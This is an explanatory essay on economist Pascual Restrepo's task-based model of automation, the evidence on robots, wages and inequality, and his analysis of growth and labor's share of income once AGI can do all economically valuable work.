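# Pascual Restrepo on work and growth when AGI makes human labor unnecessary

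## How Restrepo's task model of automation works

Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale University who studies how automation affects jobs, wages, inequality and growth. He finished his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016. He then held a fellowship at Yale, followed by a post at Boston University, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Pascual Restrepo*. He returned to Yale in 2023 or 2024 (published accounts differ). Since 9 May 2025 he has also sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The council advises Anthropic on AI's effects on labor markets and growth, according to *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025). Restrepo discloses the seat in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), his paper on what happens to growth and wages once computers can do all economically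 valuable work.

That paper builds on a model of production that Restrepo developed over the preceding decade, mostly with the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In this task model, an economy produces output by completing many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Automation means using machines or software for tasks that people did before. Economists had more often treated new technology as making workers more productive in everything they do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) objected in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* that no real technology works like that. They added that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, would have had nothing to fear from such a technology.

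### From tasks to wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo set out the model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They place all tasks on a line that runs from N−1 to N, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do the tasks below a point I, and people do the tasks above it. When N rises, new tasks appear at the top, where people have the greatest advantage, and the oldest tasks drop out at the bottom, so the line's length stays at 1.

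The simplest version uses what economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function. Under this assumption producers spend the same amount of money on every task, whatever its price: if a task becomes half as expensive, they use twice as much of it. Workers receive all the spending on the tasks they do, and those tasks cover a stretch of length N−I on a line of length 1. The labor share, which is the fraction of national income paid to workers, is therefore:

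labor share = N − I

Dividing labor's income by the number of workers gives the wage:

wage = (N − I) × output per worker

Automation raises I, which shrinks N−I and reduces demand for labor. This is the displacement effect. But firms adopt machines because they are cheaper, so output per worker also rises, and higher output increases demand for labor in the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks raise N and widen the range of tasks that people do, which is the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, concluded that automation always lowers the labor share and may or may not lower demand for labor, while new tasks always raise both.

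Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks and workers do 60 of them, so the labor share is 60%. If machines then take over six of the workers' tasks, the labor share falls to 54%. The wage is now 54% of output per worker instead of 60%, so output per worker has to rise by 11.1% (60/54 = 1.111) to keep the wage where it was. The wage falls by 5.5% if output per worker rises by 5%, and rises by 8% if output per worker rises by 20%.

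An 11.1% gain is a lot to expect from automating six tasks in a hundred. In the Cobb-Douglas version, automating a task raises the logarithm of output by the task's share of spending times the logarithm of the ratio of a worker's cost in that task to a machine's. The table applies this rule to the six tasks, holding the number of workers and the capital stock fixed. The costs are averages, measured at the prices in effect as machines take over each task.

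| Cost of a machine relative to a worker in the six tasks | Change in output per worker | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +1.3% | −8.8% |
| 50% | +4.2% | −6.2% |
| 17% | +11.1% | 0 |
| 10% | +14.8% | +3.3% |

In this example, a machine that does the work for half the price benefits the firm that buys it but lowers the average wage by about 6%. Wages rise only if machines are nearly six times cheaper than workers.

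Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like those in the first row "so-so." These technologies displace workers but raise productivity little, because the machines are just good enough for firms to adopt them. If two machines displace the same number of workers, the one that raises productivity more is better for wages.

The table leaves out investment. Automation raises the return on capital, so firms build more machines, and the extra capital makes the remaining workers more valuable. In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo showed that the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect in the long run if capital keeps growing until its return falls back to its original level. With machines that cost 80% of what workers cost, the wage in the example would then end about 2% above where it started, but the labor share would stay at 54%. So the wage loss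 from so-so automation may be temporary in this model, but the loss of labor share lasts until new tasks arrive. The paper also divides workers into two skill groups and finds that automating low-skill work widens the wage gap between them, while automating high-skill work narrows it. In both cases, displaced workers compete for other workers' tasks, which shifts part of the loss onto those workers.

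### What keeps labor's share stable

Acemoglu and Restrepo note that over two centuries of automation, the labor share stayed roughly constant and wages grew about as fast as productivity. If automation always lowers the labor share, something else must have raised it. They argue that new tasks did, by appearing about as fast as machines took over old ones. Their example is American farming, where mechanization from the second half of the nineteenth century cut both employment and labor's share of farm income. Overall demand for labor still rose, because manufacturing and services created clerical jobs and a range of specialized blue-collar and white-collar work.

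In the model, I and N moved up together. If machines advance from I = 0.40 to I = 0.46 on the line while the newest task moves from N = 1.00 to N = 1.06, the labor share starts and ends at 60%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote the 2018 paper largely to show why this need not be a coincidence. In their model, researchers choose between inventing ways to automate existing tasks and inventing new tasks for people, depending on which is more profitable. When automation outpaces the invention of new tasks, labor becomes cheap relative to machines. Replacing workers then saves little, so further automation becomes less profitable, while new tasks become more profitable to invent because the labor they require costs less. Research shifts toward new tasks, N catches up with I, and the labor share recovers.

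The recovery is complete only if the burst of automation was temporary. If automation becomes permanently easier to invent, perhaps because of a general advance in computing, the same forces still bring the economy to a stable path, but with a lower labor share than before. The mechanism does not guarantee that the new level will be comfortable for workers or that the adjustment will be quick.

The 2018 model also allows for full automation, depending on the long-run cost of capital relative to the wage. If capital is cheap enough, firms prefer machines even for newly invented tasks, inventors gain nothing by designing work for people, and the economy settles in a state where machines do everything. Automation and new tasks stay in balance only when capital is too expensive for this. Restrepo had thus modeled a world without necessary human labor well before his AGI model, though as one of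 two possible outcomes and without much detail on what workers would earn. In that world, people with no tasks of their own would offer to do any task in which they could undercut a machine, so the cost of the machine would set their pay. The simple wage formula misses this because, read literally, it gives a wage of zero once N−I is zero.

The stabilizing mechanism depends on the model's assumption that workers are always relatively better at newer tasks than at older ones. This assumption fits the history of clerks and engineers reasonably well. It is harder to defend for a technology that learns new tasks as readily as old ones, and the argument includes no independent reason to expect that humans will always have their advantage in newer tasks.

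### Which kind of AI

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Work* (2018). They treated AI mainly as a new round of automation, with the usual displacement and countervailing forces. They rejected both the view that AI would end human work and the view, common among economists, that technology always raises the demand for labor in the end. Besides the productivity effect and investment, the countervailing forces included improvements in machines that already do a task, which raise output without displacing anyone because workers have already left that task. But they argued that these forces are incomplete because, even when wages rise, output per worker rises faster, and only new tasks can restore the labor share. They also warned that workers might lack the skills that new tasks require, which would slow the adjustment and reduce the productivity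 gains.

*The Wrong Kind of AI?* treats the direction of AI as a choice. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that industrial robots have a fairly specific economic use, replacing people in narrow tasks. They describe AI as a "technology platform" that companies can develop in many directions, including some that create work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo thought jobs training and monitoring AI systems would be too few to support broad prosperity, so they looked for new tasks elsewhere in the economy. Their main example is teaching. A teacher today addresses the whole class, partly because nobody has the information needed to fit lessons to each student. Software could collect that information as students work and recommend what to do with each one. Schools would then need more teachers, with more varied skills, to give the individual lessons. In healthcare, similar tools could allow nurses and technicians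 to offer diagnosis and advice that they cannot offer now. In factories, augmented reality (displays that overlay information on what a worker sees) could help people do high-precision work next to robots.

The teaching example relies on the idea that students have different "learning styles", for which psychologists have found little support in proper tests. The proposal doesn't need this idea, since students do differ in what they already know and where they get stuck. A more serious problem is that the example assumes people will give the individual lessons. Software that can work out what a student needs may also be able to teach it, so a machine might do the new task.

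Acemoglu and Restrepo give many reasons why companies might not develop job-creating AI by themselves, even if it is productive, and some are stronger than others. One is that inventors do not capture all the benefits of their inventions, but this is equally true of automation and new tasks. Another is that researchers tend to follow whichever approach is already ahead, which would entrench a bias toward automation but does not explain how it began. Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame the outlook of large technology companies, which they believe are keen to remove fallible humans from production. This may be right, but it is hard to measure.

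The arguments about cost are firmer because they both suggest that firms automate too much. The United States taxes employment and subsidizes investment in equipment, so a machine may be cheaper than a worker for a firm but not for the country as a whole. Worker rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn in another job, have the same effect. Suppose someone is paid $30 an hour but could produce $20 an hour elsewhere, and a machine can do the same job for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by automating, but society loses $5 because it spends $25 on the machine to free labor worth only $20.

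Acemoglu and Restrepo admit that they have no definitive evidence that research money is going to the wrong kind of AI. They establish only that there is little reason to trust the market to find the right balance, which is a more modest claim than their title might suggest. One of their supporting arguments is also dated. They expected AI to be so-so in areas such as image and speech recognition, because people are good at these things and machines, at least at first, were not. That reasonably described much of the AI of 2019, but machines have since become very good at both. In the model, better machines have a larger productivity effect but also make it possible to automate more tasks, so workers may or may not gain from the improvement.

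### Tools that help workers without replacing them

A current objection is that the model wrongly focuses on automation. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, cite growing evidence that people use today's AI more often to assist workers than to replace them. They accept that production consists of tasks but leave out automation, and ask how AI affects productivity and wage inequality when it only makes workers better at their jobs.

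They build two models. In the first, using AI takes special expertise, and progress widens the range of tasks in which that expertise is valuable. Those who have it gain most, so inequality can increase. When more people have this expertise, productivity gains are larger and inequality rises less. In the second, AI tools change which tasks people can do with their existing skills, and workers move between tasks in response to wages. Productivity then depends heavily on tasks that very few people can do, because a shortage of workers there limits the rest of production. Wage inequality depends more on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A better tool can relieve a shortage without reducing this crowding, so productivity and inequality may move in the same direction at one stage and in opposite directions at another. This makes education and training much more important for policy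 than the direction of invention.

Restrepo could best reply that his framework already covers such tools. In *Tasks at Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) bring together later versions of the task model, with many industries and many kinds of workers, and use them to interpret recent labor market trends. They distinguish technologies that make workers better at their existing tasks from those that automate tasks or create new ones. In the simple formula, if AI makes people more productive in the tasks they already do, N−I stays the same and the wage rises in full proportion to output per worker. In the earlier example, a 5% gain in output per worker from this kind of AI would raise the wage by 5%, whereas the same gain from automating six tasks would lower it by 5.5%.

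This reply is a stronger defense of the framework than of Acemoglu and Restrepo's emphasis on automation. If most AI assists workers, the displacement effect is minor for now, and the questions Agrawal and colleagues raise about who can use the tools become more pressing. But assistance is often hard to tell from automation. If writing a contract is one task, a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct makes the lawyer better at that task. If drafting and correcting are separate tasks, the program has automated the drafting. The first description implies a stable labor share and the second a falling one, so researchers can choose between them by looking at what happens to pay and employment where firms adopt the technology.

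## What the evidence says automation has done to jobs and wages

Much of the evidence on automation comes from industrial robots, which are useful to study because they do work that people used to do, such as welding, painting and assembly, without an operator. In his 2024 survey of the field, *Automation: Theory, Evidence, and Outlook*, Restrepo concluded that research broadly supports the displacement effect. It is harder to determine how many jobs automation has eliminated and how much of the rise in inequality it explains.

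### Robots and local employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied the United States between 1990 and 2007. The country's stock of robots grew about fourfold from 1993 to 2007, an increase of roughly one robot per thousand workers. No data exist on how many robots each local area installed, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it from the industries in each area. They divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labor markets, and calculated:

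exposure to robots = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

They also made a small correction for each industry's growth. An area with a tenth of its jobs in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers, and the rest in industries that added none, has an exposure of 2.

Simply comparing areas with high and low exposure to robots could mislead, because an American industry might install robots in response to problems that could cost jobs anyway, such as a wage dispute in car plants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American exposure from the robots that the same industries added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. An American wage dispute gives European factories no reason to buy robots, so adoption that occurs in both places should mostly reflect better technology. These countries were ahead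 of the United States largely because their populations were aging faster. A shortage of middle-aged production workers encourages firms to develop and adopt robots, which other countries then import.

This method fails if something else affected the same industries on both continents. Acemoglu and Restrepo found little sign of that. The industries that added the most robots were not generally those that faced the most Chinese competition or had the most routine jobs. Areas with high exposure to robots had also followed the same employment and wage trends as other areas from 1970 to 1990.

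| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | In the area, relative to other areas | In the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population in work | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs per robot | about −6 | −3.3 |

The local figures come fairly directly from the data. The national ones are smaller because robots in one area make goods cheaper for people elsewhere and raise the income of shareholders across the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate these benefits with a model of trade between areas, and they advise more caution with those estimates.

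The loss of six local jobs per robot includes jobs outside the factory, so it can exceed the roughly three people whose work a robot is assumed to do. When factory workers lose income, they spend less in local shops and on building work and personal services, and these businesses then employ fewer people. In the model, such businesses account for about two-thirds of the fall in local demand for labor.

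The estimate implies a national loss of about 400,000 jobs by 2007, which is small relative to the economy. The local effect of Chinese imports was about two and a half times as large. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the local employment effect was about 40% smaller and the wage effect about 40% larger. They suggest that some jobs may have returned as wages in the affected areas continued to adjust.

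The study's main weakness is its dependence on the car industry, which used 38% of all robots. Differences in car employment explain 67% of the variation in exposure between areas, so anything else that hurt car-making towns in those years could distort the results. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by separately estimating the effects of robots in car making and in other industries. The effects were similar, although the estimates for other industries were less precise.

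### Why other studies found no net job loss

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) used the same robot data to compare industries across 17 countries. They found that robots raised productivity and wages and reduced low-skill employment, but did not significantly reduce total employment. Wolfgang Dauth and coauthors found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs in Germany but that growth in service jobs made up for the loss. In France, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found that manufacturers that adopted robots went on to employ more people.

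The French result is the easiest to reconcile with the American one, because the firms that adopted robots took business from their competitors. Suppose an industry has two firms with 1,000 workers each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 1,100 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 850. Someone who looks only at the first firm would conclude that robots create jobs, although the industry has lost 50. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that in France, employment fell in the industry as a whole even as adopters expanded.

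Surveys of firms have the same limitation, because firms that adopt automation can't report what happened to their competitors. In the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, which asked more than 300,000 American firms about automation and related technologies, adopters reported a greater need for skills but little clear change in their own employment.

Graetz and Michaels compared industries, so their results also leave out job losses that spread to other local businesses, which the American estimate includes. If layoffs at a car plant close a nearby restaurant, the restaurant's job losses appear in a study of local areas but not in a comparison of car making with other industries.

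The German finding conflicts with the American one even though Dauth and coauthors also studied local labor markets. Differences between the countries may explain this. Germany exports more than six times as much robotics equipment per worker as the United States, so robots create some jobs there for the people who make them. Its workforce is also aging, and where workers are scarce and expensive, a machine saves more money, so the productivity effect is larger. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown that they account for the whole gap. The figure of 3.3 jobs per robot is best read as an estimate for the United States in a particular period, and may not apply to other countries or technologies.

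### Have new tasks kept up?

Robots are only one form of automation, and studies of them provide little evidence about the new tasks that might offset it. In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure the effects of both automation and new tasks across the whole private sector since 1947.

Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe tasks directly, so they inferred changes in tasks from the labor share in each industry. The labor share can also change because wages rise faster or slower than the cost of capital. They calculated how large this change should be and attributed the rest to tasks. For example, if an industry's labor share falls by 3 points and prices explain 1 point, they count the other 2 as displacement. If it rises by more than prices can explain, they count the excess as reinstatement. They averaged these changes over five years to reduce the effect of errors in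 the data.

| Contribution to yearly growth in total pay per person | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Total growth, including smaller effects | 2.5% | 1.33% |

In the decades before 1987, new tasks almost exactly offset automation. After 1987, automation displaced workers from tasks faster and new tasks for them appeared more slowly, which reduced demand for labor by about 10% over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30%.

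The table also shows that slower productivity growth, not automation, was the main direct reason pay grew more slowly. Total growth fell by about 1.2 percentage points a year. Slower productivity growth accounts for almost 0.9 points of that fall, and the shift in tasks for only about 0.3. The two may be connected, since new tasks also raise productivity, but how closely cannot be determined from this calculation.

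With this method, anything else that lowers the labor share can also look like automation. If companies gain market power and raise their prices, a larger share of income goes to profits, and the method records displacement even if no machine has replaced anyone. In support of their reading, Acemoglu and Restrepo showed that measured tasks shifted away from labor in industries with more robots and routine jobs, and toward labor in industries with more new job titles.

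*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on new work. It matches workers' own descriptions of their jobs to the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which the bureau updates as new occupations appear. In 2011–2023, 18.3% of workers held jobs with titles added since 1970, such as artificial intelligence specialist and conference planner. In 1950, 7.2% held jobs with titles added since 1930.

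The recent figure covers five decades and the older one only two, so the two are almost the same per decade. Autor and colleagues warn against this comparison because employment in new jobs does not build up at a steady rate. New work may have continued to appear at a similar pace while doing less to offset automation, which would fit the slowdown in reinstatement after 1987. A new job title counts as new work even if it replaces an old job, whereas reinstatement requires labor's share of an industry's income to rise.

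The kind of new work has changed more clearly than the amount. In 1950, over 40% of people in new jobs worked in middle-wage production or clerical and administrative support. Today over 40% are professionals or managers. New work also goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same occupation. A machine operator who loses a job to a robot is therefore unlikely to get one of the new jobs, even if there are enough of them.

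New work pays about 1.8% more than existing work for similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, and 3.8% more if it involves new technology. The premium is about 4.7% for job titles added since 2000 but disappears for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues attribute it to scarce expertise, which loses value as more people acquire it. Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) model the skill premium, the extra pay of skilled workers, in a similar way. In their model, new technologies first raise demand for expertise, and the skill premium then fades as knowledge spreads and the technologies become routine.

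### Wage inequality and the loss of well-paid jobs

Since 1980, real wages have stagnated or fallen for American workers without a college degree and risen for more educated workers. In a 2022 paper on tasks and wage inequality, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation accounts for 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades.

Acemoglu and Restrepo returned to the question in a paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026. In the working-paper version, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), they divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether people were born in the country. They then estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines took over between 1980 and 2016. A group scores high if many of its members did routine jobs in industries where robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery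 had reduced the labor share. The method assumes that firms automated only routine tasks, and did so at the same rate for every group within an industry.

People with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15–20% of theirs. When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than others did, its average wage fell by about 20% relative to theirs, after adjustments for education, sex and the growth of different industries.

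The new element is worker rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Some jobs pay rents because of union contracts, licensing rules or an employer's wish to keep workers motivated. Rents can make it profitable for a firm to buy a machine that costs more than the displaced labor is worth elsewhere, and they affect which jobs firms automate. Suppose two equally productive workers could each earn $20 an hour elsewhere, but one earns $20 and the other $27. If a machine can do either job for $22 an hour, the firm automates only the $27 job.

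The US tax system adds to the incentive to automate. In a 2020 study with Andrea Manera, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate was over 25% on labor, compared with about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for this targeting in two ways, first by looking at wages within each group. If automation removes a group's best-paid jobs, wages should fall most for the group's higher earners. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group's wage distribution but by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, wages fell about as much as at the bottom, as their model predicts if machines cannot yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

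The second test followed workers' movements between jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo identified high-rent jobs by how much they paid compared with what similar workers earned, how much people's wages fell after a layoff, and how rarely people quit. Quit rates help separate rents from extra pay for unpleasant work, since people have less reason to keep a job if its high pay only makes up for its unpleasantness. On every measure, groups exposed to automation moved out of high-rent jobs. The central estimate is that automated jobs had paid about 35% more than workers could earn elsewhere.

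In a model of the whole economy that uses these results, automation accounts for 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for the displaced groups and 10 from lost rents. *Study*, MIT's news article on the paper (Dizikes 2026), attributes a fifth of all growth in income inequality to lost rents, but they account for a fifth of automation's contribution. The 52% estimate covers only differences in average pay between groups, so it does not explain, for example, the growing fortunes of the very rich.

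Lost rents matter more for productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that these losses offset 60–90% of automation's productivity gains. The range depends mainly on how large the rents were, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a displaced worker can earn $20 an hour elsewhere and a machine costs 30% less than the worker's current wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that 30% saving for all automation.

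| Rent in the automated job | Wage | Cost of machine | Firm saves | Economy gains | Share of saving offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24.00 | $16.80 | $7.20 | $3.20 | 56% |
| 35% | $27.00 | $18.90 | $8.10 | $1.10 | 86% |
| 50% | $30.00 | $21.00 | $9.00 | −$1.00 | 111% |

The first two rows come close to the published range. In the full model, automation raised productivity by only 0.3–1.3% between 1980 and 2016, but would have raised it by 3% without these losses. Total US productivity, measured the same way, grew by about 30%, so almost all of that growth came from other sources. In the central case, automation raised the average worker's real wage by only 0.5% over the 36 years, instead of 4.5%.

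The 30% saving is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from evidence on industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to software and other machinery because they lack separate figures. If machines instead cost half as much as the workers they replaced, lost rents of 35% would offset about 52% of the saving in the simplified calculation. This assumption affects the size of the productivity loss but not the finding that firms target well-paid jobs.

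### The case for labor market institutions

Many economists give more weight to institutions such as unions and minimum wages. They argue that workers without degrees lost good wages because they lost bargaining power. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) documented a long decline in worker rents and attributed it to weaker unions and greater pressure from shareholders. This could also explain why the best-paid members of a group lost most, since they had the largest rents to lose.

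The second test by Acemoglu and Restrepo helps separate the two explanations. A weaker union lowers pay in the same job, whereas automation eliminates the job and the worker takes a worse one. The test holds each job's rent fixed and counts only moves between jobs, so pay cuts in surviving jobs cannot produce the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that minimum wages do not explain the pattern within groups, and in their 2022 paper they found no major role for the decline of unions.

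This is good evidence that automation destroyed well-paid jobs, but it does not show how much of the rise in inequality automation caused on its own. Weaker unions also push workers into worse jobs, by making it easier for firms to close well-paid plants or move work abroad. High union wages give firms more reason to automate, and the threat of automation makes those wages harder for unions to defend. An estimate that attributes 52% to automation has to assign these joint effects to one cause or the other. The figure therefore supports the claim that automation was a major cause more strongly than the claim that institutions were a minor one.

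### Early evidence on AI

Almost all of this evidence predates modern AI. Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Restrepo (2022) examined American online job vacancies from 2010 onward and found that workplaces whose tasks suited AI hired more AI specialists and fewer other workers. The effects were too small to detect in whole occupations or industries. More recent data show a clearer change among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. Like the local estimates for robots, this gap is relative, so converting it into a national number of lost jobs requires further assumptions.

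## Growth and wages when computers can do all work

All of this evidence comes from economies in which machines can do only some tasks. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would follow if computers could do every kind of work and the supply of computing kept growing. He does not forecast when, or whether, these conditions will hold.

### The two premises

Restrepo measures how hard a task is for computers by α, the amount of compute (computations per unit of time) that it takes to match one worker. If L people and q units of compute work on the same task, then:

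work done = L + q/α

The first premise is that α eventually becomes finite for every task and settles at some positive level. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, as knowing how to turn compute into any kind of valuable work. Some tasks may still take so much compute that nobody bothers to automate them. Physical work counts too, because computers can control machines, and "compute" then includes the energy they use. The second premise is that the economy's total compute, Q, is finite at any moment but grows without bound.

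Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science, logistics and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it stay bounded. His examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. He calls the examples illustrative, and some are debatable, since he lists policing as a bottleneck but judicial work as supplementary.

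The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the paper in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast. Benzell takes bottlenecks to be tasks that are at least as hard to replace with other tasks as in the Cobb-Douglas case. When everything else becomes abundant, a bottleneck that stays scarce keeps or increases its share of spending, while the share of supplementary work shrinks. Fradkin says the word "bottleneck" confused people at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper, because they took it to mean the one step in a process that AI cannot yet do.

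### Why computers take over every bottleneck

Under the two premises, output grows without limit because the economy could always spread its growing compute over all tasks. If only people kept doing one of the bottleneck tasks, the amount of this work would stop growing, since the number of people is fixed in the model, and the value of one more unit would rise without limit. The value of compute in its other uses would not rise without limit, so at some point it would be worth moving compute to this task. Supplementary work may never be automated, because its value could stay below the cost of the compute forever.

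This is consistent with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries gain from trade by concentrating on what each does relatively best, even if one is better at everything. The principle does not require both sides to specialize. A country that is large enough makes both goods, and only its small trading partner specializes. Restrepo's slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, use the example of AI making bread and people making wine. If AI made only bread, the supply of bread would grow forever while the supply of wine stood still, and people want both, so AI would make wine too. In the AGI economy people are the small country, and they concentrate on the tasks that would take the most computing power if computers did them.

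### What workers earn

Once computers do part of every task, a worker in a task with an α of 4 contributes exactly as much as four units of compute. Workers and compute can then be added together in the same units. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output, so output is proportional to the total:

output = A × (Q + labor measured in compute)

A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output:

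wage = A × compute-equivalent units

A worker's compute-equivalent units are the amount of compute, α, needed to do the most compute-intensive task the worker can do. Once AGI arrives, pay reflects how much compute the worker saves, instead of how scarce the worker's skill is.

Suppose output is √(X1 × X2), where X1 and X2 are the amounts of work done in two tasks. The first task has an α of 1 and the second an α of 4. Each has ten workers, who cannot switch tasks. Before AGI, output is √(10 × 10) = 10 and each worker earns 0.5.

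After AGI, all compute goes to the first task until Q reaches 30, because matching a worker there takes less compute. From then on, computers do part of both tasks. Together, the workers are worth 10 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 50 units of compute, so the economy has R = Q + 50 units. Output is highest when those units are split evenly between the tasks, so X1 = R/2 and X2 = R/8. Output is then √(R²/16) = R/4, or (Q + 50)/4, and A is 0.25. Workers in the first task earn 0.25 and those in the second earn 1.

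| Compute (Q) | Output | Total pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before AGI) | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 950 | 250 | 12.5 | 5% |
| 9,950 | 2,500 | 12.5 | 0.5% |

Output grows a hundredfold between the second row and the last, but pay does not change. Better algorithms would not change it either. If both values of α fell by half, a unit of compute would produce twice as much, but each worker would be worth half as many units. Long-run wages depend only on how much compute each task requires relative to the others.

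Supplementary work offers no way around this. Let M stand for √(X1 × X2), and add a third task with ten workers and an α of 4:

output = M + 0.5 × M × X3/(M + X3)

(Simply adding 0.5 × X3 would not do, because output could then grow without limit through the third task alone, and the first two would no longer be bottlenecks.)

As M grows, the wage in the third task rises from 0.125 before AGI toward a limit of 0.5. Replacing one of these workers would take 4 units of compute, which could produce 4 × 0.25 = 1 elsewhere, so people still do all of this work. If α were 1, computers would do some of it and the wage would settle at about 0.26. Pay in supplementary work therefore has a ceiling of A × compute-equivalent units. Restrepo explains that people keep such work because so many workers are already available to do it that their pay is too low to justify using compute.

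Restrepo raised the possibility that growth will not depend on many of the jobs people do now, and that these "may never be automated." In the *Fortune* article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) presented this as a prediction that most human work will not be automated. Whether that happens depends on how much work turns out to be supplementary and how much compute it would take, and the model determines neither. If all work is a bottleneck, computers end up doing some of every task.

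### Why new tasks no longer protect the labor share

In the 2018 model, new tasks could keep the labor share stable because people were always relatively better at them. The first premise of the AGI model removes that protection, since a new task would also have a finite α. However many tasks people invent, the labor share cannot exceed this limit:

labor measured in compute / (Q + labor measured in compute)

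New tasks can raise the limit only if they are harder for computers than the old ones, and their α must grow as fast as Q to hold the labor share steady. In the two-task example, keeping that share at 50% when Q is 950 would require the 20 workers to be worth 950 units of compute instead of 50. Their average α would have to rise from 2.5 to 47.5 and keep rising as long as compute grew. The model allows for a continuing series of such tasks, but progress in AI usually reduces the compute needed for a given task.

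### Work that only people can do

The labor share falls to zero only if no bottleneck is reserved for people. In *Discussion*, their conference comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this condition holds. They argue that for some products the human is part of what customers pay for. People watch sport, for example, to see other people struggle and win, so no amount of compute could replace the athletes.

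If no amount of compute could do the second task in the example, output at a Q of 9,950 would be 316 instead of 2,500. Wages in that task would be almost 16 instead of 1 and would still be rising, and workers would receive just over half of all income.

Restrepo also answers a related objection, that machines lack the "human touch." He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child better care because a machine provided it. He argues that enough compute can make up for what a machine lacks, so the human touch makes α high but not infinite. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but it does not address sport, where the human performance is the product.

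In his slides, Restrepo accepts that the value of arts and sports may come entirely from watching people perform, but he doubts that they are bottlenecks. They have to compete with AI-generated entertainment, and their value depends on local culture. For example, he says the American football star Tom Brady would be poor if he were Colombian. Even if everyone considered some art form infinitely valuable, only a few people would earn growing wages from it.

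That last reply works for stars, whom millions can watch at once. It is weaker for personal services such as nursing or waiting tables, where a customer who wants a person needs that person's time. Thompson and colleagues also point out that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. Restrepo's model excludes this shift because it uses a single formula with constant returns for both production and what people want, so a richer society wants the same things in the same proportions. The shift alone would not preserve the labor share, since computers could meet the new demand. But if people spent a steady share of their growing incomes on services that only humans could provide, the labor share would not fall to zero. The combination of shifting demand and human-only services seems to be the strongest challenge to Restrepo's conclusion.

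Thompson and colleagues believe that most of the results would still hold under a looser definition of AGI, in which computers need only do enough tasks for output to grow without limit. But under that definition, the labor share would not necessarily fall. If computers could do only the first task in the example, output would still grow without limit, yet workers would keep half of the income. The share falls to zero only if the value of the work left to people also stays bounded.

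Their objection to constant returns in production implies that output will grow more slowly than compute if growth also requires something that neither people nor computers can readily make, such as rare earth minerals. Owners of the minerals would then receive part of the income, but this would not restore labor's share.

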